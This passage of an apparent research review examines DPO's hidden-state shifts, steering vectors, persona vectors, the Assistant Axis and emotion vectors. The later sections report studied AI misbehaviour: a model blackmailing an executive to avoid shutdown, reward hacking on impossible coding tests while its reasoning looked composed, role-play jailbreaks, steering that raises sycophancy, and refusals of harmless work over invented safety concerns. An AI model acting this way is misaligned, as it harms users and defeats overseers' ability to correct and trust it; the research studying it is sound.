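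These regularities are strong, but the shift can still vary more between prompts than the term "rank one" implies. A cosine of 0.94 is an angle of about 20 degrees, so the component of the shift perpendicular to the average is 34% as long as the shift itself. Across the reported range, it is between 28 and 39%. Because the second singular value is so small, this remainder must be spread over many directions, as it would be if it were specific to each prompt. It could be noise, or it could encode the difference between the question about France and the one about Spain.

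It is also unclear what the shared part represents. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A base model often continues a prompt in ways no assistant would, so training on assistant-style responses could shift this hidden state towards the same few openings for every prompt. That would produce a large shared shift with little connection to values. Training a copy of the model on the preferred responses alone would help separate this effect from a change in values, but the paper doesn't include this control.

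The paper also uses the symbol v* for two different things. In the experiment, it is the average shift between the two models, which is what the cosines describe. In the conclusion, it is e_w − e_l, the difference between two output vectors, which is what the derivation covers. Raina and colleagues find that hidden states lie further along e_w − e_l after DPO, so the two vectors overlap to some extent, but the paper doesn't report the angle between them. Without that angle, the measurements don't confirm that the shared shift comes from the mechanism in the derivation.

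The distinction also matters for the steering experiments. The researchers added e_w − e_l, the difference between two tokens' output vectors, to the base model's hidden states. A judge model rated the resulting responses as better aligned, and toxicity fell, but stronger steering eventually made the text drift from the request. Adding this difference raises the first token's logit relative to the second's by construction. If the researchers used each prompt's own preferred token, the vector already contained information about the preferred response.

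### How much a single vector can do

Another way to test the claim is to measure how much of DPO's effect one vector can reproduce. The clearest figures come from work on toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer of GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. DPO lowered it to 0.208, while subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. They set the steering strength so that both methods worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text by about the same amount.

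In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in four models with a different toxicity classifier. They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model or run into another to see what they cause. They copied the trained model's average activations into selected neurons of the untrained model. These neurons are units inside the feed-forward networks, and each adds its own small vector to the residual stream.

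| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Steering with the probe | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patching four large groups of neurons | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Steering with one direction, found without preference training, achieved 50% of DPO's reduction in Mistral, 63% in Llama, 70% in GPT-2 and 94% in Gemma.

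However, the data may favour this result. To create the dispreferred responses, Lee and colleagues used a method that pushes the model's activations towards toxicity as it generates text, guided by the same kind of probe. Yang and colleagues used pairs made the same way. DPO was therefore training the model to undo something close to a steering vector, so it isn't surprising that a steering vector had much of the same effect. Preferences about honesty or good reasoning may not reduce to one direction so easily.

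*MetaSteer* provides some evidence on which preferences act like a fixed steering vector. For 150 concepts in six models, it compares the average shift produced by its DPO-trained adapter with the CAA vector for the same concept. The two agreed best for changes that affect the whole text, such as its language or format, and less for concepts such as how to frame an argument or develop a discussion, where the right change depends on the context. Poor agreement with CAA doesn't rule out some other fixed vector, as noted in the paper, but it is evidence against a single account for all preferences.

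*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with BiPO steering vectors more directly, on two harder tasks. It also compares DPO with the paper's own small controllers, which change the outputs of a few attention heads while the weights stay fixed. In the first task, the model summarises online posts, and a judge compares its summary with a human's. In the second, the model answers questions from a supplied document that contradicts what it learned in training.

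The first two columns of the table give the share of summaries preferred to the human-written summary. The other columns give the share of answers that contain the document's answer and, after the slash, the share that contain only that answer. The Llama 3 models in the two tasks had different starting points.

| Method | Summaries: GPT-J 6B | Summaries: Llama 3 8B | Questions: Llama 3 8B | Questions: Qwen2 7B |
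|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.4 | 71.4 | 59.4 / 3.7 | 39.3 / 0.2 |
| DPO | 62.1 | 84.7 | 88.9 / 44.0 | 79.3 / 3.9 |
| BiPO vector | 51.9 | 78.0 | 82.0 / 70.8 | 84.9 / 75.2 |
| Controllers, every token | 61.7 | 79.1 | 81.9 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 16.3 |
| Controllers, prompt only | 52.8 | 82.8 | 82.5 / 64.7 | 66.8 / 25.0 |

On summaries, the BiPO vector produced 42% of DPO's improvement in GPT-J and half in Llama. On questions, it beat DPO on both measures in Qwen. In Llama, more of its answers were exact matches than DPO's, but fewer contained the right answer. A single vector can therefore do as well as DPO when the model has to follow a document, but on these figures it falls well short when the model has to pick out and condense what matters in a post.

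The controllers came closer to DPO on summaries, although across all the tasks they had only 256 to 16,384 trainable parameters. For questions, each controller was a constant vector, like an ordinary steering vector for one attention head. For summaries, it was a small matrix, so the change it made depended on the head's current output. That flexibility may explain the better scores, but so may the way the controllers were selected, since Zhang and colleagues tried 16 for summaries on 40 posts and used the results to choose the final eight.

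On film reviews, adding constant vectors at four attention heads of GPT-2 Large made the text as positive as DPO did, while changing the model's next-token probabilities slightly less. BiPO didn't reach that level of positivity at any strength tested.

The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues used DPO models that others had released, without matching the training data or compute. Their results also can't show that DPO works by adding a vector, since two methods can produce the same behaviour in different ways. When they transferred controllers from the starting models to the DPO models, the best summary scores rose from 62.1 to 68.6 in GPT-J and from 84.7 to 87.0 in Llama. If DPO had already made the same change as the controllers, we might expect a smaller benefit from making it again.

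### Where training makes its changes

Raina and colleagues place the effect of DPO near the end of the network. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the shifts between the base and trained models lay mainly along one direction in layers 22 to 30. The trained model's hidden states also varied along fewer directions than the base model's, with a sharp drop from about layer 22.

This shows where the shift is easiest to see, but it may begin earlier. Many small changes in the first 20 layers could add up in the residual stream to a clear shift by layer 22, much as the effects of Sinii and colleagues' vectors from different layers converged by the end of the network.

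*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) finds the main effect in the middle layers instead. The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's data. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the tuned model, then measured how much the probability of the preferred response rose relative to the rejected one. A sparse regression, used to explain the effect with as few layers as possible, kept only layer 8.

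In a further test at layer 9, Chaudhury kept only the four main components of the tuned model's activations. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations, which suggests that the difference lies in very few directions.

Several details make this weaker evidence than it appears:

- The text puts the four components at about 15% of the variance, while the table gives 98.6%. If the higher figure is right, they contain nearly everything in the activations, and it isn't surprising that they have nearly the full effect.
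- Chaudhury extracted the components from the tuned model's activations rather than from the difference between the two models. They may therefore describe the model's activations in general and not what tuning changed.
- The coefficient for layer 8 is negative, at −0.18. A larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. Neighbouring layers also tend to change together, and with only 80 pairs a sparse regression can keep one of them almost arbitrarily.
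- The paper describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate preference training.

The weak effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last layer, only the conversion to logits remains, and the result should nearly match the tuned model's. A small effect there would mean the two models barely differ on this measure. The large effect in the middle could then come partly from joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. Chaudhury describes the study as limited to one pair of models, and its finding about the middle layers needs a cleaner test.

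Studies of the layers' internals find changes almost everywhere. After DPO, every set of weights in Lee and colleagues' models had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the weights that promote toxic words were still present. In GPT-2, small changes across many earlier neurons added up to a consistent offset that moved the residual stream out of the region where the toxic neurons become active.

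Most of the neurons that produced this offset were nearly inactive on the toxic prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so it still adds a tiny amount of its vector in reverse. DPO had shifted these vectors in the direction opposite to the offset, so the negative activations reversed the shifts and produced the offset. Because the change was spread over so many neurons, the model could avoid toxic text while keeping its other abilities largely intact.

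This offset, reported in 2024 before *D-STEER*, is the strongest evidence for the steering-vector account. But Lee and colleagues found a different pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where DPO mostly turned the toxic neurons off through gates, the parts of the feed-forward network that control how much of each neuron's output gets through. A gate responds to the current hidden state, so its effect can vary from prompt to prompt, unlike a fixed vector's. Raina and colleagues studied the same model with different preference data. The two findings can both be true, since gates throughout the network could still produce similar shifts at the last layer.

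Yang and colleagues then showed that the toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for 24% of the effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small changes across all the neurons. After training, between 52 and 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more. These changes largely cancelled, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

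The four groups in the table of toxicity scores contain the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after training. Some point towards toxicity and became less active, while others point away from it and became more active. Each set is split by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The groups make up about half of all the neurons, so this doesn't trace the effect to a small part of the network. The larger reductions make sense because the patch leaves out the neurons whose changes increased toxicity.

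These findings are consistent with a low-rank shift. If a thousand neurons each write slightly more along one direction, the total shift is along that direction, even though no small group of neurons is responsible for it. DPO's total effect on the last layer can therefore be low-rank and still depend on changes throughout the model. Yang and colleagues measured changes only along the toxicity direction, so their results don't show how much changed along others.

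Zhang and colleagues add that a model's components still work against each other after DPO. Their Residual Competition Maps show which components increase the preferred answer's lead and which reduce it. They set one component's output to zero, run the rest of the model and measure how the lead changes. If it shrinks, that component was increasing the lead.

They applied this to the 32 attention layers of Llama 3 8B on 300 questions where the document contradicts the model's knowledge. In 283 of them, at least one layer raised the wanted answer's lead by more than 0.5 logits and at least one lowered it by more than 0.5. For example, when a document stated that Kering owned Arsenal Football Club, the model answered "Kering". Layer 30 raised that answer's lead by 1.8 logits, while layer 1 lowered it by 6.8. These figures come from removing one layer at a time, so they don't add up to the model's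 total preference. Removing a layer means setting its whole output to zero, which is unusual for the model, so some of the effect may be general disruption.

DPO changed the effect of a layer by 1.00 logits on average. In eight of the 32 layers, the average effect changed direction, either toward the wanted answer or away from it. After training, 11 layers still pushed away from the wanted answer on average. A vector added early in the network could cause some of these changes, because later layers respond to it nonlinearly. But the maps don't fit the idea that DPO only adds a vector just before the output.

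### Whether subtraction undoes it

If DPO amounts to a steering vector, subtracting that vector should bring back the base model. Raina and colleagues tried this by replacing the trained model's hidden state with

h_DPO − λv*

As λ rose from 0 to 1, the trained model's alignment and safety scores fell steadily, and around λ = 1 its behaviour nearly matched the base model's.

This result partly follows from the earlier measurements. If every trained state is approximately the base state plus v*, subtracting v* gives approximately the base state, which the unchanged output vectors then turn into approximately the base model's predictions. The experiment also shows that the prompt-specific remainder had little influence on these average scores. It doesn't show that the remainder is unimportant for individual answers, or that the rest of the network has returned to its earlier state.

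The paper also cites two other works as having shown this kind of reversal, but papers with the cited titles don't appear to exist. The first citation's identifier belongs to *Layer by Layer* (2024), a study of how instruction tuning affects what models represent about more than 60 language tasks. The second's belongs to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which is about keeping models stable while they process very long streams of text. The claim that subtracting one vector undoes DPO therefore rests on the paper's own experiment with one main model.

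Lee and colleagues provide sounder evidence that DPO is easy to reverse, using a different method. In GPT-2 after DPO, they multiplied by ten the weights that control when seven toxic neurons activate. This raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. In Llama 2, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. Forcing open the gates of eight neurons raised it to 0.217, and scaling another part of the same neurons raised it to 0.244, which undid just under half of DPO's effect.

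Anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can undo any training, so how easy the reversal is matters more than whether it is possible. The seven-neuron edit is informative because it is so small, and it shows that GPT-2 had kept the ability to write toxic text. The partial result in Llama suggests that the larger model had either lost some of that ability or had more ways of suppressing it. For safety, this matters most for open models, whose users can make such edits themselves.

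### Behaviour and belief

None of these experiments tests the claim in the paper's title that models "learn to behave, not to believe". Raina and colleagues don't define belief or measure it. They infer its absence from the simplicity of the shift, but the number of directions in a change doesn't show what the change affects. A single direction could carry something that much of the model's later processing depends on, such as whether it represents a statement as true, and a change along hundreds of directions could amount to a long list of memorised phrases.

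A test of belief would have to examine how the model applies a value outside the training examples. If DPO has taught a model to object to deception, the test could check whether it still objects when the request uses unfamiliar words, when the deception is one step in a longer plan, or when a small change to the facts makes the same act honest. Raina and colleagues list consistency across paraphrases and counterfactuals as a goal for future training methods. Measuring that consistency would also have been the natural way to test their claim.

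The questions about documents show why contrasting behaviour with belief can mislead. In one, the document listed Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*. Before any DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct correctly replied that the actual director was Tim Burton. When Zhang and colleagues switched off one attention head, the model gave the document's answer instead. They selected this case and nine others like it after checking 866 questions, so it doesn't show how often switching off a single head changes the answer.

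Preference training on this task is meant to make the model report what the document contains. Losing the fact that Burton directed the film would make the model worse, so the developer wants to change its behaviour and leave the underlying knowledge in place. With toxic text or deception, the developer may want to remove the underlying knowledge too. If the last-layer shift looks the same in both cases, it can't show whether that knowledge is still there.

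## What steering shows about a model's own choices and character

Treating a steering vector as something the model believes or wants conflates three claims. The first, reading, is that a probe can predict a trait or choice from the model's hidden states. The second, control, is that adding the vector changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it more honest or more cruel. The third, normal use, is that the model relies on the same direction when nobody is steering it. Each claim needs its own test, because a direction can pass one and fail another.

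### A vector for choosing between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for a direction behind a model's own choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, everyday chatbot requests and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to pick. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the hidden state h at the token that ends the user's message:

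predicted utility = w · h + b

The learned weights w are the preference vector. On new tasks, predicted utilities correlated with measured utilities at 0.87, and still at 0.83 when the training data excluded the topic being tested. A similar probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the preference vector seems to capture more than what a task is about.

To test whether the vector could control the model's choices, the researchers put two tasks in one prompt. At layer 23, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6% of the average norm at that layer. Over 150 pairs, shown in both orders, the model chose a task with probability of about 0.01 when they subtracted the vector from its tokens and added it to the other's, and about 0.99 when they reversed the signs. A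 random vector of the same length had no effect.

Steering only one of the two tasks was less effective. When both were harmless, subtracting the vector from one reliably made the model less likely to choose it, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly. Gilg and colleagues chose the maximum strength after seeing the results, and 38 of the pairs contained a task they had used earlier when searching for a layer. Neither is likely to explain such a large effect.

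Steering had most of its effect in layers 17 to 26, whereas the probe generalised best at layer 32. In an activation patching experiment, the researchers ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copied the hidden state at the end-of-message token into the original run. Copying it at a single layer changed almost no choices up to layer 24, more than half from layer 28 to 34, and almost none from layer 35. The model seems to compare the tasks in the middle layers, gather the result at the end of the message, and read it from there before layer 35. If so, steering has to influence the decision before layer 32, where the probe detects it.

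Steering had little effect on choices in Qwen3.5 122B, a much larger model, even though a probe could read its preferences. The probe's correlation with utility was 0.95 at its best layer, but steering at that layer changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Even a steering vector twice as long as the average hidden state changed it by no more than 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, so other ways of steering might work better.

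### The same vector in different characters

A prompt can make Gemma play someone with different preferences, such as a man who takes pleasure in other people's suffering. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart, and read the preference vector after a response that carried out the task. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The text-embedding probe scored the harmful versions lower in both cases, so a description of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, the gap shrank but the harmful versions still scored lower.

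The vector also controlled Gemma's choices when the model played six different characters. Steering both tasks moved the chance of choosing one of them from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. It made even the evil character choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the vector just increases obedience to the prompt. On open-ended questions, adding the vector made the evil character crueller, raising a judge's score for evil from 3.1 to 4.9, but the default assistant's score stayed at the bottom of the scale.

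So the vector stands for something like "what the current character favours", not a fixed list of likes and dislikes, although the characters share it only in part. The default assistant's probe predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of just 0.24. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, probes hardly transferred between the two versions, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05.

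### Tracking and limiting changes in character

Fine-tuning can change a model's character without anyone intending it. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed measuring this change as the distance that the model's average hidden state moves along the vector for a trait. They found that this distance correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model later showed. They also proposed screening data before training by measuring how far it lies along each vector. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea. Training on data written in an evil character's voice moved a model further along the evil vector than training on bad advice did, and made it more evil.

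Screening can miss the danger, though. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model's readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose, as the proposal predicts.

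The researchers then taught the model 12 false facts using two sets of training answers. One set asserted the false fact on instruction, while the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two sets had similar readings on all eight persona vectors tested, including evil. The readings indicated that the data were false, but not how much misalignment the data would cause.

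Persona vectors can also limit unwanted changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, the researcher adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, to keep the trait out of the weights. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested this by teaching Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Steering the model after fine-tuning returned hallucination to its original level but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination just as far and kept accuracy at 79%, with little change in MMLU scores.

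Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, got a weaker result in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on data that induces hallucination raised the trait score to at least 89%, and preventative steering at the highest strength lowered it only to between 70 and 95%. They steered one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain much of the difference.

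The hallucination vector had a larger effect on harmful requests, whose success rate fell from 72% to 4% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Tang and colleagues think that the fine-tuning data had weakened the model's refusals and that steering counteracted this. The vector's name describes only part of what it does, and the same goes for sycophancy. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), steering against a sycophancy vector raised the rate of warranted pushback from 16% to only 20%, while a vector built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%.

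Failure to extract a vector does not show that the model lacks the trait. When the standard method could not find some directions, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered them from a related fine-tuned model.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a model's default character among the others it can play, whereas persona vectors describe one trait at a time. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts and 240 questions for each. They then averaged the hidden states for each role, much as in the persona-vector method.

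Principal component analysis of these averages gave a similar main direction in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants were at the other, close to the default assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average hidden state of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the character in the prompt. When asked for its name while acting as a debugger, Qwen identified itself as a language model without steering, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that use a role to obtain them. Without steering, those prompts worked 65 to 89% of the time.

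Models also moved along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position. In a separate test on Qwen, the further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of character the model played also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

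To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. This is the target rule of Herbster and colleagues with τ as the target. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

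Capping reduced harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the setting using these same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks. They also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

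The axis seems to exist before instruction tuning. When the researchers took it from instruction-tuned models and added it to the corresponding base models, the base models more often described themselves as supportive professionals, such as therapists or consultants. The assistant's character therefore appears to draw on kinds of people the model had already learned about from text.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

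In 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion concepts in the hidden states of the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions and computed a vector for each emotion from the average activations.

In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The reading for "desperate" rose while it weighed its options and fell when it returned to ordinary emails. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering the other way lowered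 it to 0%.

The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" reading rose with each failure, until the model wrote a shortcut that used a pattern shared by all the test cases and passed them without solving the general problem. Meeting the measure of success without doing the task is called reward hacking. Steering towards "desperate" made it more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and composed, so a reader could not have detected the change from the text alone.

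Stronger steering towards an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. These blackmail results come from an early snapshot of the model, and The Decoder reports that the released version rarely behaves this way.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) also tested emotion vectors, in nine small open models with up to 3 billion parameters. In all nine, steering shifted the activations for the target emotion in the expected direction. Adding a vector should raise activations along it, so this is much weaker evidence than a change in how often a model resorts to blackmail.

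### Do value vectors follow the pattern of human values?

If vectors capture values and not just ways of answering particular questions, the vectors for different values should be related as the values are. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, computed vectors for 20 values and compared the cosine similarity of each pair with the value the circle predicts:

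predicted similarity = cos(18° × k)

Here k is the number of steps between two values, the shorter way round the circle. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart should have 0, and opposites should have −1. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarities in Qwen3.5 9B. SAS is a version of averaging that works in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder.

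| Source of the vectors | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The averaged vectors partly reproduced the circle, but the BiPO vectors' match to it was not statistically significant in either model. When the model chose between two answers, steering with averaged vectors tended to raise compatible values and lower conflicting ones. BiPO vectors changed the target value about as well, but their effects on other values were less predictable. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that trained vectors may rely on shortcuts.

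The result fits the earlier point that optimisation can find directions the model never uses on its own. It is weaker evidence that the model has human-like values. Texts about benevolence and universalism discuss similar things, so their average activations should be similar even in a model with no values. The circle still appeared when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, which rules out exact wording as the cause but not subject matter. The very small p-values were also calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. The match was worse after instruction tuning, which would be surprising if the circle measured the assistant's own values, because that stage gives a model much of its character as an assistant.

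### Does the model use the direction?

The table sets out what each line of work supports.

| Vectors | Reading | Control | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's task preferences | Strong, including on new topics | Strong in Gemma, almost absent in Qwen | Not shown; removal barely changed choices |
| Persona vectors | Good for shifts in character, poor for predicting which false data cause more misalignment | Yes, but a vector may change more than its name suggests | Not shown |
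| Assistant Axis | Moderate link with later harmful answers | Yes, in three models | Suggestive, because limiting natural drift reduced harm |
| Emotion vectors | Readings rise in fitting situations | Large changes in blackmail | Suggestive, because the reading rises as the behaviour develops |
| Value vectors | Partial match with the human circle | Yes, in multiple-choice tests | Not shown |

Steering can produce a behaviour without using the model's usual route to it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines directions that make a model decline to answer when it lacks knowledge. Earlier steering experiments had added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself, which moved activations far outside their natural range. Swapping in values from another ordinary run had a weaker effect. A very large steering vector can trigger computations that normal variation along the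 direction never triggers.

Steering with the preference vector took a push of at most 6% of the hidden state's norm, which may not be small for a single direction. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 dimensions. If their length were spread evenly, the part along any one direction would typically be about 1.4% of the norm, and the strongest push would be more than four times as large.

A more direct test is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour survives. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96% the same. The model evidently doesn't need the preference vector to choose between tasks, even though adding it can decide the choice. The information may be spread over several directions. A new probe trained on what was left after the removal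 predicted utilities almost as well for familiar kinds of task, but not for new topics.

In other cases, removal does work. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with derailed responses from all 80 layers of a model. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but not the behaviour. If a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can add it back, so a failed removal is weaker evidence than a successful one unless it covers the whole network.

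By this standard, the patching experiment on Gemma is good evidence that the model uses the hidden state at the end of the message when it chooses. But patching replaces the whole state, so it doesn't show that the preference vector is the part that matters. Some of the information in the state is only about position. The copied state changed 84% of choices when the tasks were the same. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, it still changed 31%, apparently by favouring whichever task was in the same position.

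### Why a vector is not a belief or a desire

Even a direction that passed all three tests might represent a concept rather than a state of the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. For example, when Claude writes a story, its emotion vectors track the feelings of the characters. A model needs such concepts to predict human text, because fear affects what a person says next.

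The directions also appear very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B after only 0.22% of pretraining, long before the model was trained to be an assistant. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. An "evil" vector can therefore begin as knowledge of how cruel people talk. Because quite different directions can steer the same trait, successful steering with one of them does not show that it is the trait itself.

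It is also hard to tell which concept a vector represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the "desperate" vector might represent a kind of situation, such as facing a threat with no good options, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Steering would change behaviour in either case, so the blackmail experiment can't show which reading is correct.

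Measuring belief raises a similar problem. The preference vector scores true statements higher than false ones in Gemma, although nobody trained it to. But when a prompt tells the model to play a compulsive liar, false statements score higher. Because the order depends on the role, the score is a poor measure of what the model takes to be true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that three plausible measures of belief disagreed after training on false answers. The model wrote the false answers but still gave the true ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions, while a truthfulness probe became steadily worse at telling the two apart.

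Adding more of something a model wants should make it keener to act, but adding the preference vector did this only up to a point. Gemma refused harmless requests at one extreme because of invented safety concerns, and at the other it turned down work as beneath it.

Anthropic defends words like "desperate" as useful because they point to a measurable pattern of activity that affects what the model does. This is a reasonable case for the vocabulary, and Anthropic says the vectors are not evidence of subjective experience. Gilg and colleagues similarly claim only that Gemma represents how favourable a task is in the current context. Some theories of consciousness treat such representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad, and the experiments do not test whether Gemma has such experiences.

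## What can go wrong when models are steered

A vector labelled "joy" can affect a model's users whether or not it corresponds to any feeling in the model. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards joy and found that the model became more biased, was easier to talk into giving harmful answers and protected private information less well. It also corrected fewer false claims in users' questions. Steering towards anger also reduced these corrections and made the language more toxic, but the model protected private information slightly better. Asking for joy in the prompt made the model less safe too, so the problem isn't limited to vectors.

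### Side effects on safety and accuracy

Tests of knowledge and reasoning can easily miss such changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods. Among other aims, they tried to make the models hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured how far the scores on all the other tests had moved:

side effects = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

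Squaring the changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling. If one test score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero, but this measure gives 10.

Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattery, and moral and political judgements moved much more, by about 5 points in two models and over 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination also changed the models' political answers. Gemma 2 2B agreed more with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones, with shifts ranging from 28% to the left to 25% to the right.

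Steering for warmth can also cause safety problems that tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding mostly miss. Before the human trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the researchers ran 12 benchmarks on Llama 3.1 70B with their relationship-seeking vector. At strengths between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy rose steadily with strength, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5.

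Fine-tuning for warmth has a similar side effect, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). Five models retrained to sound warmer made 10 to 30% more mistakes on subjects such as medical advice, and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. Models retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, so retraining a model to change its tone doesn't by itself cause the errors.

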